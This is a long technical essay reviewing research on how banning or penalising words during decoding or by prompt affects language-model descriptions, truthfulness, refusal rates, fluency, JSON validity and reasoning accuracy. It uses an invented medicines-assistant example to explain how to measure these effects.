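With reasoning off, 34 of the 194 descriptions gave away the answer under either decoding ban, against 25 without a ban and 6 under the prompted one. The likely mechanism is simple. Blocking the words most closely related to the target raises the probability of everything else, including the target itself, and no instruction told the model to avoid that word. With reasoning on, the leaks were frequent enough that the prompted ban obeyed the rules more often than either decoding ban. (The runs with reasoning also used a repetition penalty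 of 1.2, so reasoning is not the only difference between the two halves of the table.)

When a developer penalises a model's usual words, the model may switch to another word that the developer didn't think to forbid. This risk applies to anything the prompt doesn't specify.

### Did the bans improve the descriptions or damage them?

Candussio and colleagues suggest, based on the judges' scores, that a decoding ban pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model that sees the list of banned words in its prompt becomes overcautious and leaves out useful information. They also suggest that blocking tokens makes the output less descriptive than steering does, because the steered model keeps the ideas connected with the forbidden words.

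These readings are compatible, since a ban could produce better descriptions than prompting but worse ones than steering. But both rest on small differences. With Gemma as judge, the target reached the top ten for 33 of 194 cards under backtracking and 22 under prompting. With gpt-oss as judge, the counts were 17 and 7. When gpt-oss wrote the descriptions with its reasoning off, the Gemma judge did better with the decoding bans than with prompting, while the gpt-oss judge did slightly worse.

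Results from human guessers give the first reading some support. The guessers identified the target from 24 of 63 descriptions written under decoding bans (38.1%), 9 of 29 written under steering (31.0%) and 15 of 64 written under prompting (23.4%). If bans and prompting were equally good, a gap this large between them would still occur about 7% of the time.

Part of that gap could also come from descriptions that contained the target word. About 10% did, averaged over the models and both decoding bans. If the human guessers saw them at the same rate, about 6 of their 63 descriptions included the answer, so they could guess it without a precise paraphrase.

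The evidence that the ban produces worse descriptions than steering is weaker. The Gemma judge favoured steering over the ban in advance by 41 cards to 34, but the gpt-oss judge favoured the ban by 15 to 11, and so did the human guessers. Of the steered descriptions, 43.3% contained a forbidden word or a relative of one. Those words are the best clues, so steering may have scored well with the Gemma judge partly because it often failed to suppress them. Comparing only the descriptions that obeyed the rules would be fairer.

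It is more plausible that a ban makes descriptions somewhat worse than having no ban. Both judges did best with Gemma's unrestricted descriptions, although the gpt-oss judge did only one card better with them than with backtracking. Any player loses good clues when the listed words are banned, but people cope well. On a different set of cards, human players guessed the target from 85% of the descriptions that other people had taken time to write under the same rules.

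The judges are also a problem. Even on human descriptions, the Gemma judge never ranked the target first and placed it in the top ten at most 30% of the time, so it will miss many differences between good and bad descriptions.

The researchers checked 160 entries and found problems that a single score would not show. In 25 of them, the description was nonsensical or unrelated to the target. Other descriptions were of something related to the target, such as one for "carpenter" that described woodworking as an art and never mentioned a person. Some descriptions also switched from Italian to another language, usually English, French or Spanish. This happened in none of the descriptions under prompting, 6.35% under decoding bans and 44.83% under steering. A list of banned words in one language does not block their synonyms in another.

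The study gives good evidence that banning words during decoding removes them and can make an unlisted word more common. It does not show whether the replacements are better or worse than those a prompt would produce. It also provides little evidence about hedges, which express doubt rather than describe the subject of the sentence.

### Evasion and truthfulness

Latitude's answer about France is one output from a 2020 model. There is very little evidence on how often penalising particular words makes a model evade a question, and the nearest measurements come from watermarking.

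A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that lets software recognise it as a model's output. KGW, a common method, randomly divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each step and adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. A text with unusually many green tokens probably came from the watermarked model. Since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, adding 2 to the green logits has the same effect as subtracting 2 from the red ones. When a quarter of the vocabulary is green, KGW at δ = 2 is therefore equivalent to a soft penalty of λ = 2 on three quarters of the tokens, with a new list at each step.

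The lists are not based on meaning, so this resembles penalising a placebo list, a set of unrelated tokens used as a control. It can show how a bias that disturbs the model's choices in general affects truthfulness, but it can't isolate the effect of a bias on hedges. It also affects far more tokens than a ban on three expressions would.

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested KGW and a second method, Gumbel, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o mini score each answer from 0 to 5. Truthfulness fell in all four models under both watermarks, and it fell more under KGW.

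In one example, adding a watermark changed a correct answer into a false one. Llama 8B was asked how to get a credit card in a dog's name. Without the watermark, it replied that this was highly unlikely and cited regulations. With the KGW watermark at δ = 2, it said the applicant would have to meet specific requirements, beginning with a valid identification number for the dog.

Among larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became substantially less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their normal scores. The Qwen results are not fully consistent, because Verma and colleagues also report that truthfulness fell at every size in a separate comparison of four sizes, including 14B. The safest conclusion is that a general bias on tokens can make a model less truthful, by an amount that depends on the model.

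Truthfulness recovered when the researchers generated two or four watermarked answers and chose the best with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. It did not recover when they kept the most fluent of several watermarked answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the reward model, because the model without a watermark had only one attempt at each question.

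For evidence on abstention, Verma and colleagues counted refusals on 680 harmless questions that look dangerous at first sight, such as how to kill a Python process. The effect differed in direction as well as size:

- Phi-3-Mini refused more often, by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel.
- Qwen2-7B refused less often, by 7.0% and 9.1%.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B hardly changed.

Gumbel shifted refusals more than KGW did, which is odd because Gumbel leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. It picks each token using scores it computes from a secret key and the preceding tokens. One possible explanation is that every answer follows the same few formatting tokens, so with a single key, the opening word of every answer would get the same scores. This could push answers across the whole set of questions towards refusal or away from it. In that case,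 much of the shift comes from using one fixed key, and an ordinary token penalty would not reproduce it.

Even if these figures carried over to word bans, they would not answer the main question about evasion. The researchers measured truthfulness and refusals on different sets of questions, so nobody can tell how many correct answers became refusals and how many became false. The 0-to-5 scale has no separate score for an answer that avoids the question, and "France is a country" might score quite well on it. The watermarking results are a reason to test for evasion after adding a penalty, but they can't be used to estimate how much to expect.

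### Measuring what is left of the behaviour

The developer of the medicines assistant therefore has to measure both the residual behaviour rate and the change in the answers on the assistant's own questions. To measure the change, someone has to grade each answer as correct, wrong or not attempted.

In an invented example, the developer collects answers to the same 1,000 questions with and without a penalty on a list of hedges:

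| Out of 1,000 answers | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a banned word | 400 | 10 |
| Hedge, in any words | 400 | 250 |
| Correct | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong | 200 | 260 |
| Not attempted | 100 | 40 |

The penalty cut the share of answers containing a banned word from 40% to 1%, but it cut the share that hedge only from 40% to 25%. At least 240 of the 250 answers that still hedge must do so in words that are not on the list, such as "some doctors advise".

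The number of correct answers is the same, but there are 60 more wrong answers and 60 fewer that the assistant declined to attempt. For someone asking about a dose, "I don't know" is much safer than a wrong number. Another model could instead evade questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Its accuracy would then fall, but a grader who marked every answer as either right or wrong would mistake the evasions for false statements.

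The developer can use a judge model to count the answers that hedge, but it must detect hedges equally well whether or not they contain the banned words. Suppose it detects 95% of hedges that contain a banned word and only 40% of the others. If it raised no false alarms, the developer would measure a fall in hedging from 38% of answers without the penalty to 11% with it, when the real fall was from 40% to 25%.

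The judge's instructions should therefore describe the behaviour and leave out the list of blocked words. The judge could assess hedging by whether the answer presents its main claim as uncertain, and refusal by whether the answer declines to do what the user asked. The judge should also see the user's question, since "it depends on your weight" may be an evasion in one conversation and a correct answer in another. The judge should not see which answers came from the penalised model.

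A person then needs to mark a sample of perhaps 100 answers from each version by hand and compare the marks with the judge's. Each version needs its own comparison because a judge that works well on the original answers may fail on the new wording. Another test is to rewrite clearly hedged answers without any listed word, keeping the same degree of doubt, and see whether the judge still marks them as hedged.

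Larger samples also give more precise rates. A measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 answers, but between 8 and 9 points with 100. A single output, such as the phone-number refusal, can show that a kind of replacement occurs but not how common it is.

Grading needs a reference answer for each question. Besides open refusals, "not attempted" should include "I don't know", advice to ask someone else with no answer attached, and true statements that don't answer the question. An answer that gives a wrong dose and then recommends a pharmacist is still wrong. In the invented example, comparing each question's answers with and without the penalty would show whether the 60 extra wrong answers directly replaced abstentions, or whether some answers also changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

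The developer could keep adding to the list from the 240 answers that hedge in new words, but each addition is likely to be less specific than the last. "Some" and "advise", for example, are ordinary words that a medicines assistant needs. If a second, longer list makes the banned words less frequent but leaves the residual behaviour rate at around 25%, the developer should stop adding words and try another method.

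## Measuring fluency and writing quality

A longer list can also make the writing worse. Of the studies that have measured this, Antislop is the most useful here because it compares four ways of removing the same overused phrases from Gemma 3 12B's stories and scores the results. Hard token bans and backtracking work while the model writes, and DPO and FTPO retrain the model.

The lists held 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 patterns. Under the published settings, the shortest list has 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases, all far more common in the model's stories than in human writing.

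### Four ways to remove the same phrases

The token ban put a logit bias of −100 on the first token of each pattern, and thousands of such bans remove much of the ordinary vocabulary.

Backtracking returns to the first token of a listed phrase once the whole phrase has appeared, and lowers that token's probability at that one position:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

Here s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. The software then draws again, but only from tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's, a rule known as min-p. If the same token comes up again, the software keeps the phrase and stops checking that position, to avoid an endless loop.

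Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model has written "The art of". "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the runner-up, "Mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the formula divides 0.99 by 100, giving 0.0099. "Mural" is a twentieth as probable as that, so a min-p of 0.1 excludes it and the model still writes "Tapestry". At s = 0.4, backtracking removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories, but let the model use a phrase freely when the prompt asked for it three times.

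Backtracking also gives a different result from a step-by-step ban in the invented example about the capital of France, where banning "think" raised "I know" from 6% of answers to 60%. With a hard ban on the phrase "I think", backtracking returns to the start of each answer that contains it and excludes "I" there, so those answers all become "Paris". The result is 94% "Paris" and 6% "I know". The exact result, from discarding every answer that contains the phrase, is 87% and 13%. Backtracking is therefore inexact too, but here it produces too few "I know" answers rather than too many, so it doesn't add false confidence.

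Each time the software goes back, it can also record the token it rejected and the plausible alternatives. Paech and colleagues used these records to train the other two versions. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a standard training method that makes a preferred continuation more likely relative to a rejected one. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With a low β, the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens can keep moving apart long after the preferred token's logit has become the higher of the two.

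Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues designed for this job, trains on several alternatives at once. It minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The preference term pushes the logit of each alternative above that of the rejected token, and switches off once the lead reaches a set margin.
- The target term penalises the alternatives and the rejected token for moving away from their original logits, but leaves them a small range in which they can move freely.
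- The non-target term penalises any movement in the logits of all the other tokens.

### What happened to the stories

GPT-5 scored 1,000 stories from each version for spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, repetition, and overall quality. The table gives the combined score out of 100 and the lexical diversity (variety of words and phrases) relative to the original model, which is set to 100.

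| Version | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

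Backtracking removed every listed pattern, and its stories scored above the original model's. Token banning did worst. Its score fell to 28 with 8,000 patterns, and its stories were repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider it unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

FTPO's score never fell more than 1% below the original. The paper's text gives DPO's drop as 6 to 15 points, but the scores in its table give drops of 4.8, 9.6 and 13.2 points. In both cases, the drop grows as the list gets longer, with no increase in suppression.

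DPO's poor results are partly due to its β setting, which was 0.1 in these runs. With β = 1.0 and a list of 1,000 patterns, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% but removed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO still did better, but a developer who already has a DPO pipeline need not expect a large drop in quality.

The reassuring result for FTPO also comes from short stories, in this case about 30,000 tokens long and scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The original model scored 51.3 and the FTPO versions scored 47.5, 49.4 and 52.3. The version with the shortest list scored lowest for no obvious reason, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The DPO versions scored 36.6, 34.8 and 26.9, which is too low to be explained by noise.

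Paech and colleagues also took FTPO apart to see which of its safeguards mattered:

| Version of FTPO | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 67.9 |
| Preference term never switches off | 98.2% | 19.6 |
| No target term | 94.5% | 39.7 |
| Stronger target term | 55.9% | 69.7 |

The second version ranks best of the four by count of banned phrases, even though its output had collapsed into single words repeated over and over.

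Even the standard version is easy to overtrain. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 company post by Paech, applies FTPO to reasoning models that repeat one passage until they run out of space. On an early version of one small model, FTPO cut the share of answers with such loops from 10.2% to 1.4%. But longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

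In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) independently found the same pattern. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with FTPO and checked it on 400 new prompts. The version they stopped training early had no detectable loops and kept its scores on seven ability tests. The version trained on all the data still looped on 23 to 26 prompts, depending on the detector, and did much worse on six of the seven tests. FTPO made no net difference on a second model, for which they had about a tenth as many training pairs.

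One round of suppression may not be enough, because new stock phrases can replace the old ones. The Antislop pipeline therefore runs at least twice and checks for newly overused phrases after the first round. Liquid AI similarly found that removing the tokens that started loops could expose other tokens that also started them.

### The cost in speed, and how far the results carry over

Backtracking throws away text the model has already written. In Paech and colleagues' tests, it cut tokens per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. They describe these as worst cases. Their faster program also generates text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete, so it throws away more text.

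Blocking a short list of hedges should add much less overhead. If the software checks every 20 tokens, as in the published settings, and a 200-token answer contains one blocked "I think", the model rewrites at most about 20 tokens, or 10% of the answer. The extra request also adds some delay.

The collapse of token banning on these long lists is also limited evidence about how it would perform on short ones. A list of twenty hedges is a hundredth the size of the shortest list here, and banning three or four well-chosen tokens is unlikely to ruin the output's grammar. The first-token method would still be a very poor way to block "I think", because it would ban "I".

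Stories are also an easy test, because nearly any name can replace "Elara" without making the story worse, while a sentence about a drug dose has few good alternatives. The rubric doesn't cover truth, so a well-written answer that gives the wrong number of tablets could get full marks. Language models gave the scores, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the ratings and for tests outside creative writing.

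I would take the ranking of the four methods seriously for long lists of stylistic clichés. For hedges, I would try backtracking first, because it is the only one that blocks a whole phrase without retraining the model or banning the phrase's first word everywhere.

### Repetition penalties and output with required symbols

A small error does much more damage in output that another program has to read than in a story. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, marks its structure with braces, commas and quotation marks, and one wrong mark can make the whole output unreadable.

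Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, tested how a repetition penalty affects structured output. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, wrote JSON to fit 200 real-world schemas, which specify the fields an output must contain. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. This fell to 95.5% at a penalty setting of 1.1 and to 23% at 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 came from schemas that required almost nothing.

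The collapse occurs in more than one program for running models. At a penalty of 1.3, 24% of outputs were valid in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp. Limiting the penalty to the last 64 tokens, llama.cpp's default, reduced the valid share to 12%. A similar limit improved prose in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but in JSON the recent tokens include many of the punctuation marks that the model must produce next.

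Required symbols break first because the format keeps calling for the same few, and each has already appeared. The penalty lowers them exactly as it would lower a word in a loop. Current software divides a positive logit by the setting θ (and multiplies a negative one, so that the penalty always lowers it). If the right symbol has a positive logit z and leads an unpenalised runner-up by a gap g, it loses first place when

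g < z × (1 − 1/θ)

For this model, the top logit is typically about 24.8. At θ = 1.1, the right-hand side of the formula is 2.3, so a comma remains the top choice if it is at least ten times as probable as the runner-up. At θ = 1.3, the right-hand side is 5.7, and the comma has to be about 300 times as probable. On a second programming model, the formula predicted almost perfectly which tokens would change.

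When a word is penalised in prose, the model's next choice is often a decent synonym. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) describes code as having almost no such alternatives at structural points, and a closing brace likewise has almost no substitute. Small risks also add up. If an output needs 100 symbols and each has a 99% chance of surviving the penalty, only about 37% of outputs will be intact.

The right setting also depends on the model. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, but it changes z, and so the strength of a repetition penalty. Hollows ran five models with 5 added to every logit and again with 5 subtracted. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. No tokens differed with a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount, as logit bias does.

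Hollows also lists subtractive penalties as safe for JSON, but this conclusion is based on their form, not on a test. A penalty of λ on a comma still drops it below the next-best token whenever its logit leads by less than λ. The frequency penalty needs particular care because it subtracts more each time a token appears. At a setting of 0.5, it subtracts 6 from the logit of a comma that has appeared 12 times, slightly more than the 5.7 in the example above.

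A fixed penalty on hedges doesn't affect braces and commas, but it can change the values between them. Suppose the medicines assistant has to fill in a field with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the developer has banned "unsure". The model will write "yes" or "no", and the output will pass every format check.

This damage varies from model to model. Lazaridis and colleagues asked two Gemma 4 models for a long program in the language Rust, 30 times at each penalty setting. At 1.15, both models passed every time. At 1.3, the larger model still passed every time, but the smaller E4B passed 8 times and otherwise drifted into invented commands, such as "writable!" for "writeln!". To pass, a program only had to end or break off in clean code, so some of the eight may not run. In the smaller model's refusals, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus".

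A penalty can reduce performance at even lower settings when the task is mostly copying the input. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), a penalty of 1.05 lowered Qwen3-4B's score on German from 47.6 to 45.3. The model caught slightly more errors (47.1% instead of 46.5%), but a smaller share of its corrections were right (44.9% instead of 47.8%). Someone who uses a model to edit leaflets should therefore test a penalty on text that needs no changes.

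### Why perplexity misleads

Perplexity is a tempting measure of fluency because a computer can calculate it without any readers. It expresses how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(token))

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each one. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model. Studies from 2020 and 2021 that tried to make models less toxic commonly used perplexity to measure fluency.

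Perplexity is biased against word bans, though. A penalty matters most where the banned word was the most probable choice, so any replacement is necessarily less probable. Suppose a 50-token answer contains five words that each had a probability of 60%, and a ban replaces each with a synonym at 20%. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by about 12%, even if every synonym reads well.

Scoring the text with a different model doesn't fully solve this, because models share many of their habits. Paech and colleagues found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models they profiled. A second model may well give the cliché a better score than the fresh word.

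Terrible writing can also get a good perplexity score. In a list of constellations, one of the Gemma models that Lazaridis and colleagues studied gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. After a few repeats, the next "Volans" is easy to predict, which keeps perplexity low. Zhu and colleagues report a related coherence score. Beam search, which looks for highly probable text, did much better on it than their penalty method (−0.68 against −2.15), but its text was the least diverse and least human-like of the ten methods they compared.

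Perplexity is still useful for finding passages to read, because a sudden spike can point to a garbled word or a switch of language. It should not be used to decide whether the penalised version is worse.

### How to measure fluency after a penalty

The best evidence comes from readers who compare two answers to the same question, one produced with the penalty and one without. Readers should not know which is which, and the order should be random. It helps to ask which answer reads better and then, separately, which one they would rather receive, because a reader may find the firmer answer smoother but still want the warning it left out.

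Fifty comparisons are enough to detect only a large difference reliably. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, readers preferred the penalty method to a common form of random sampling in 66% of comparisons. With 50 samples, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. A developer needs roughly 200 independent comparisons to reliably detect a true preference of 60 to 40, and nearly 800 to detect one of 55 to 45.

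A judge model can cover far more answers than human readers can, but developers have to check it against those readers. In the same comparison, Zhu and colleagues' judge favoured the random sampling by 56% to 44%. That judge was an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, so its result is poor evidence about current models. A developer can check a new judge by having it score the pairs that people have already compared. The judge should be given each pair in both orders.

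Paech and colleagues' six criteria make a reasonable rubric. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because a lower grammar score suggests broken words or missing tokens, while a lower coherence score may mean the replacements don't fit. For a medicines assistant, the developer could add a criterion for whether the answer is easy to follow.

Lexical diversity should be compared at equal length, because longer texts repeat more of their words. One solution is to slide a 500-token window along the text and average the share of distinct words in it. Many of the assistant's answers will be shorter than that, so the developer would need to use a smaller window or join answers together in the same order for both versions. Higher diversity is not always better, because misspellings count as new words, and the most diverse texts in Zhu and colleagues' tests were not the most human-like.

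It helps to record each answer's length and why it stopped. A penalty on hedges should shorten answers a little because it removes words. A larger drop suggests that the model is leaving things out or ending early, and a rise in the number of answers that reach the token limit suggests that it is repeating itself in loops.

A program can measure repetition by flagging any answer in which a passage repeats several times in a row. The developer should settle on the rule before comparing the versions, because the count depends heavily on it. On the same 400 answers, Liquid AI's detector flagged 181, while the one from Lazaridis and colleagues flagged 74. An answer without repetition may still be unfinished. FTPO removed the repetition from all 181 flagged answers, but 113 of them still ran to the token limit.

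## Measuring accuracy when ordinary words are blocked

A finished, fluent answer can still give the wrong dose, so a penalty's effect on accuracy also needs testing. Most of the research on how blocking words affects accuracy has not targeted hedges. One study used software to block the most probable word at nearly every position in the answer. Two others used prompts that told the model to avoid common words such as "is", "have" and "very".

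### Blocking the most probable token at every word

*Decoding-Level Taboo* is the harshest of these tests. Whenever the model's most probable next token would begin a new word, the software blocks that token and uses the second most probable one instead. Tokens that continue a word are exempt. At stricter settings, the software blocks the top two, four or eight candidates. The test uses no list of forbidden words, and the prompt contains no information about the blocking.

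The researchers' main measure is retention, the share of previously correct answers that stay correct. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right. Under the block, it still gets 60 of those 80 right, along with 5 of the other 20. Accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, and retention is 60/80, or 75%. Because retention leaves out the 5 questions that the block happened to fix, it can fall even when accuracy doesn't, and is best read alongside accuracy.

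They also measure how hard each block pushes the model. Injected surprisal compares the probabilities that the model gave to the blocked token and to its replacement before the block:

ΔS = log2(p_blocked / p_replacement)

If the blocked token had a probability of 60% and the replacement 15%, the ratio is 4 and the injected surprisal, ΔS, is 2 bits. If they had 99% and 0.1%, ΔS is about 10 bits. When the software always takes the most probable token, the token penalty λ must exceed 0.69 × ΔS for the replacement to be chosen instead, which is about 1.4 in the 2-bit case and 6.9 in the 10-bit case.

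### What happened to arithmetic, facts and code

The researchers tested four families of downloadable models. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruct models, which were trained further to follow instructions. The clearest results come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the models solved step by step. The table gives retention.

| Model | Base, top token blocked | Instruct, top token blocked | Instruct, top eight blocked |
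|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 93% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

These differences are far too large to be noise, although the 32B figures come from only 100 problems. Of two instruct models of similar size given the same treatment, Qwen2.5-7B kept 48% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B kept 16%. A developer can't assume that a penalty harmless to one model will be harmless to another.

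Larger models tend to keep more of their accuracy, but not always. Among the Qwen instruct models, retention rose from 6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 93% at 32 billion, then fell to 85% at 72 billion. Llama's weakness also depends on size. With the top token blocked, the 70-billion-parameter instruct version kept 75% of its normal accuracy, while the base version kept 36%.

In the three families other than Llama, each block injected more surprisal into the instruct model than into the base model, because instruct models tend to put more of their probability on the first choice. The instruct models still kept more answers, so an easier test does not explain their better results.

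Compression may also affect accuracy. The researchers ran most models in a compressed 4-bit form and repeated some runs at higher precision. The results usually agreed closely, but with the top two tokens blocked, Qwen2.5-14B instruct scored 44% in 4-bit form and 62% at higher precision, the largest gap in 50 comparisons. A developer who serves a compressed model should test the penalty on that version.

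On TriviaQA, a set of single-fact questions, the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept about half of their correct answers, a much larger share than in mathematics. A short factual answer has fewer words to block, and no later step depends on an earlier one.

Retention was lowest for code. On HumanEval, where a model writes short Python functions, it was zero for every model and setting, apart from one retained function out of 102. A keyword such as "return", like a closing brace in JSON, has no substitute.

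Accuracy also depends on where in a word the block falls. The "catatonic" problem appeared on a large scale in a separate check on 100 mathematics problems. When the researchers blocked the top two tokens only in the middle of words, Gemma-3-12B instruct got 1% of the problems right, compared with 81% when they blocked the starts of words.

### How the answers failed

The researchers read Llama-3.1-8B instruct's answers to 64 mathematics problems that it normally solved but failed when the top token was blocked. Most of the failures were easy to see. Some answers rambled and never reached a final line, while others went into loops. One problem asked for the average of 30 and 20 minutes, and the model repeated "60/2 = 30. 30/2 is 15" without giving the answer, 25. Another answer broke the number 216 into smaller and smaller sums until it ran out of space.

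Less often, the model finished normally and confidently gave a wrong number. For the medicines assistant this would be the most dangerous outcome, because a simple check for length or repetition would catch a loop but not a wrong number. An accuracy score counts loops and wrong numbers alike as wrong answers, so a developer should record them separately.

The 64 cases come from the least robust instruct model of its size, and a more robust model may fail in different proportions. Doubling the answer limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens did not improve Llama's retention, so the limit alone does not explain the loops. On other models, the block made answers longer. Mathematics answers grew by about 40% on average at the mildest setting, and those of OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 grew to between 2.4 and 2.9 times their normal length with the top eight tokens blocked.

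### Why the multiple-choice scores mean little

The same study used MMLU, a test with four options per question. Accuracy fell towards the level of guessing at every model size because of the answer format, not a loss of knowledge.

The answer to an MMLU question is a single letter, and " B" counts as the start of a new word. If the model correctly works out that the answer is B, the software blocks " B" and takes the next candidate, perhaps " C", so the answer is wrong even though the reasoning was right. Blocking more tokens sometimes raised retention again, which makes no sense if retention measures knowledge. The researchers kept the test to show this limit of the method.

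A list of penalised hedging words can cause the same artefact on a smaller scale. If it includes every form of "may", including the capitalised form, the model will fail any question whose answer is a date in May. Searching the reference answers for the penalised words before running an accuracy test helps to find these questions.

### How this compares with a short list

The method in *Decoding-Level Taboo* is far harsher than a penalty on three hedges. It removes the model's first choice at almost every word, whether that is an ordinary word like "tablet" or a hedge like "perhaps", while a penalty on a short list leaves most positions unaffected. The researchers did not test sparser versions, such as blocking only some of the words.

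To estimate the gap roughly, suppose a solution has 100 word starts and each block has the same independent risk of spoiling it. A retention of 48% then implies a risk of about 0.7% per block, so three blocks would spoil about 2% of correct solutions. They would spoil about 5% at Llama's retention of 16% and about 0.3% at Gemma's 90%.

In practice, blocking some words is riskier than blocking others. Replacing "so" with "therefore" is harmless, but replacing the name of a quantity may make an answer wrong. Hedges could be riskier than average to block, because they often come just before a doubtful claim. The calculation suggests that blocking a short list of words is unlikely to make accuracy collapse, but accuracy could still fall by a few points, which would matter for questions about doses.

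### Banning words by instruction

Studies that block specific words are closer to the developer's case. Candussio and colleagues used short lists, but their accuracy score counts the descriptions that avoided both the forbidden words and the target word, so it is a poor measure of whether a model answers questions correctly. Jehu-Appiah (2026) tested reasoning directly in *Umwelt Engineering*, though with bans written into the prompt. The theory was that a language model thinks only in words, so removing words from its vocabulary would change how it thinks.

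Three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) answered 130 questions four times each under three prompts: one with no ban, one that forbade "to have" as a main verb, and one that forbade every form of "to be". Of 4,470 completed trials, 4,344 produced an answer that could be scored as right or wrong.

| Task | Accuracy with no ban | Change without "to have" | Change without "to be" |
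|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | 76.6% | +19.1 points | +15.5 |
| Classification | 93.0% | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Epistemic calibration | 68.7% | +7.4 | −5.7 |
| Causal reasoning | 76.7% | +4.9 | +14.1 |
| Mathematics problems | 92.5% | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Analogies | 76.2% | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| Syllogisms | 100% | −2.1 | −3.4 |

Much of the improvement came from one model. Gemini got only 41.7% of the ethical dilemmas right with no words banned, and gained 46.3 points when "to have" was banned. GPT-4o-mini gained 8.3 points on the same questions, and Haiku had almost no room to improve.

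The row labelled "epistemic calibration", which looks most relevant to hedging, covers 20 multiple-choice questions about how well grounded a claim is, each with one correct option. An invented example might describe a small drug trial and ask which of four conclusions it supports. The task did not record the model's confidence in its own answers, so despite its name it could not measure calibration in the usual sense. A model could pick the most cautious conclusion every time and still be overconfident.

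Neither change in that row was statistically significant. The most striking result for a single model was that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these questions fell from 53.8% to 26.2% when "to be" was banned. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Jehu-Appiah suggests that the ban removed the phrases this model uses to express how certain it is, such as "the evidence is inconclusive".

If that were right, a ban on hedging phrases could damage a model's judgement as well as its wording, but the evidence is thin. The fall amounts to 22 fewer correct answers out of 80, all on the same 20 questions. The models also broke the "to be" ban in 51.9% of trials, compared with 7.2% for "to have". When Jehu-Appiah counted only trials in which the models obeyed the ban, the drop across the three models shrank from 5.7 points to 1.7. If losing the verb caused the drop, the drop should have been larger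 in those trials.

In a second experiment, Haiku looked for faults in 17 software problems, first with an ordinary prompt and then under each of fifteen writing rules. It found 45 of 51 known faults with the ordinary prompt, and none of the rules raised that score. It found 41 when it could not use "to be", and 39, the lowest score, when every claim had to state a confidence level. Each rule had a single run, so these gaps are only suggestive, but the gains on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to this open-ended task.

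### What changed when the study had proper controls

The prompts with bans were also longer and more demanding than the prompt without one. Any elaborate instruction might have made the models more careful, whatever words it named. Testing for this requires an active control, a comparison treatment that shares as much as possible with the real one but lacks the supposed active ingredient, like a sugar pill in a drug trial. Jehu-Appiah acknowledged this problem and ran a larger study within days.

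The new study, *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026), used the same seven kinds of task and six models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the three small ones. It had five conditions and 15,600 planned trials. One new condition banned nothing but added six questions to the prompt, such as what assumptions the model was making. The other new condition banned 20 filler words, including "very", "really" and "just". Jehu-Appiah recorded the predictions before scoring any answers, and expected the filler ban to have no effect.

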